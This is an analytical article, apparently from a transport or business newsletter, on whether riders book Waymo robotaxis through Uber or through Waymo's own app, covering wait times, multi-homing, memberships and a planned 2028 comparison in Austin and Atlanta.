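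The areas where Waymos operate in Austin and Atlanta are among Uber's fastest-growing in the United States. Uber is gaining more new customers there, and existing ones are taking trips more often. Robotaxis may well be attracting people to the app. But Uber's business in San Francisco also grew faster than in the country as a whole, without any robotaxis on its app there, so the growth in Austin and Atlanta can't be attributed to the Waymos alone.

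Uber also estimates that waits for a robotaxi in Austin and Atlanta are about 25% shorter than in other major robotaxi markets. The comparison is unfair because Uber's matching system can send a human driver when the nearest free Waymo is far away, which keeps the long wait for a Waymo out of the average. A customer using Waymo's own app has to wait for the Waymo or give up.

Uber's app can send a human driver when robotaxis aren't running, which is an advantage for people who just want to get home. During winter storms in January 2026, Uber removed robotaxis from its network in Austin, Atlanta and Dallas at its partners' request, and said customers noticed no difference. Waymo's own app would have had no cars available.

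Road to Autonomy's *Uber Is the Elizabeth Taylor of the Autonomy Economy* calls trying to get a Waymo through Uber "autonomous roulette". In February 2026, Uber said it expected eventually to let customers choose an AV from its list of ride types. If it did so in Austin and Atlanta, people who wanted a Waymo would have less reason to leave the Uber app.

### Why many riders will use both apps

Economists call it multi-homing when one person uses several competing services. This is easy in ride-hailing, because a rider with two apps can compare prices and wait times in a few seconds.

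The people in YipitData's study had gone to Waymo directly, but they still took most of their rides with Uber. Their average number of Uber trips fell 13.8%, from 18.6 in the first half of 2025 to about 16 a year later, or nearly two-thirds of their 25.3 ride-hailing trips.

Uber's claim is also weaker because riders can use more than one app. Someone may keep Uber's app for airports and trips to other cities but open Waymo's to cross central San Francisco. Uber's wide coverage gives people a reason to keep its app, but it doesn't ensure that they will choose it for trips both companies offer.

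Waymo also cannot assume that people who like driverless cars will stay with it. The app-analytics firm Apptopia found that Zoox roughly doubled its monthly users between January and June 2026, raising its share among three robotaxi apps from 15% to about a quarter. Zoox quadrupled its San Francisco service area in late March. Over a similar period, Waymo gained younger users but lost some ground among those aged 26 to 45. These figures measure app use, not rides, but they suggest that some people will try another robotaxi when it becomes available.

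Uber and Waymo both use memberships to discourage people from comparing apps. More than 35% of Uber's American ride bookings come from members of Uber One, which also covers food delivery. *The Mobility Stack* (Schackart, Brenczewski and Whitney, 2026) reports a survey by the investment bank William Blair of 282 people who use ride-hailing at least monthly. Of these, 72% used Uber most often, and 78% of that group said they were members. Waymo started a membership programme in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in June 2026, according to PulseAugur's *Waymo leads AI robotaxi market with 500K weekly rides*. Uber's is probably harder to give up, because a member who stops taking its rides may still want cheaper deliveries.

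Because riders can use more than one app, Uber doesn't have to persuade Waymo's customers in San Francisco to switch for good. It can win a single trip by offering a Lucid that is closer or cheaper than Waymo's car, but it could lose the next trip just as easily.

### Why January 2028 will be a better test

San Francisco and Austin differ in size, prices and number of Waymos, so comparing them can't show how much the app itself matters. Waymo will open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, and riders there will then be able to book the same cars through either company. If most Waymo passengers book directly, that will be good evidence that they want to deal with the company that runs the car. If they keep using Uber, convenience or habit probably matters more.

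Waymo could still affect the result by changing how many cars it makes available to Uber. With fewer cars, Uber's customers would get a Waymo less often, and bookings through Uber would fall even if people liked the app just as much. Price could also distort the comparison, because Waymo may offer discounts to attract its first customers and Uber may respond with its own. Waymo might also serve some places, such as the airports, only through its own app.

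A customer who stays with Uber might also be choosing a Lucid, if Uber has brought it to the city by then, or might not care which robotaxi comes. People in Austin will have been getting Waymos through Uber for almost three years, which could favour Uber at first, but curiosity about a new app could favour Waymo.

Researchers could address some of these problems by checking prices and waiting times in both apps at the same place and time, then looking at which app people use when the offers are similar. They may not have long to do this, because the contract expires in May 2028. If Waymo withdrew its cars from Uber then, researchers would have only about four months of bookings to study, many of them from people trying Waymo's app for the first time.
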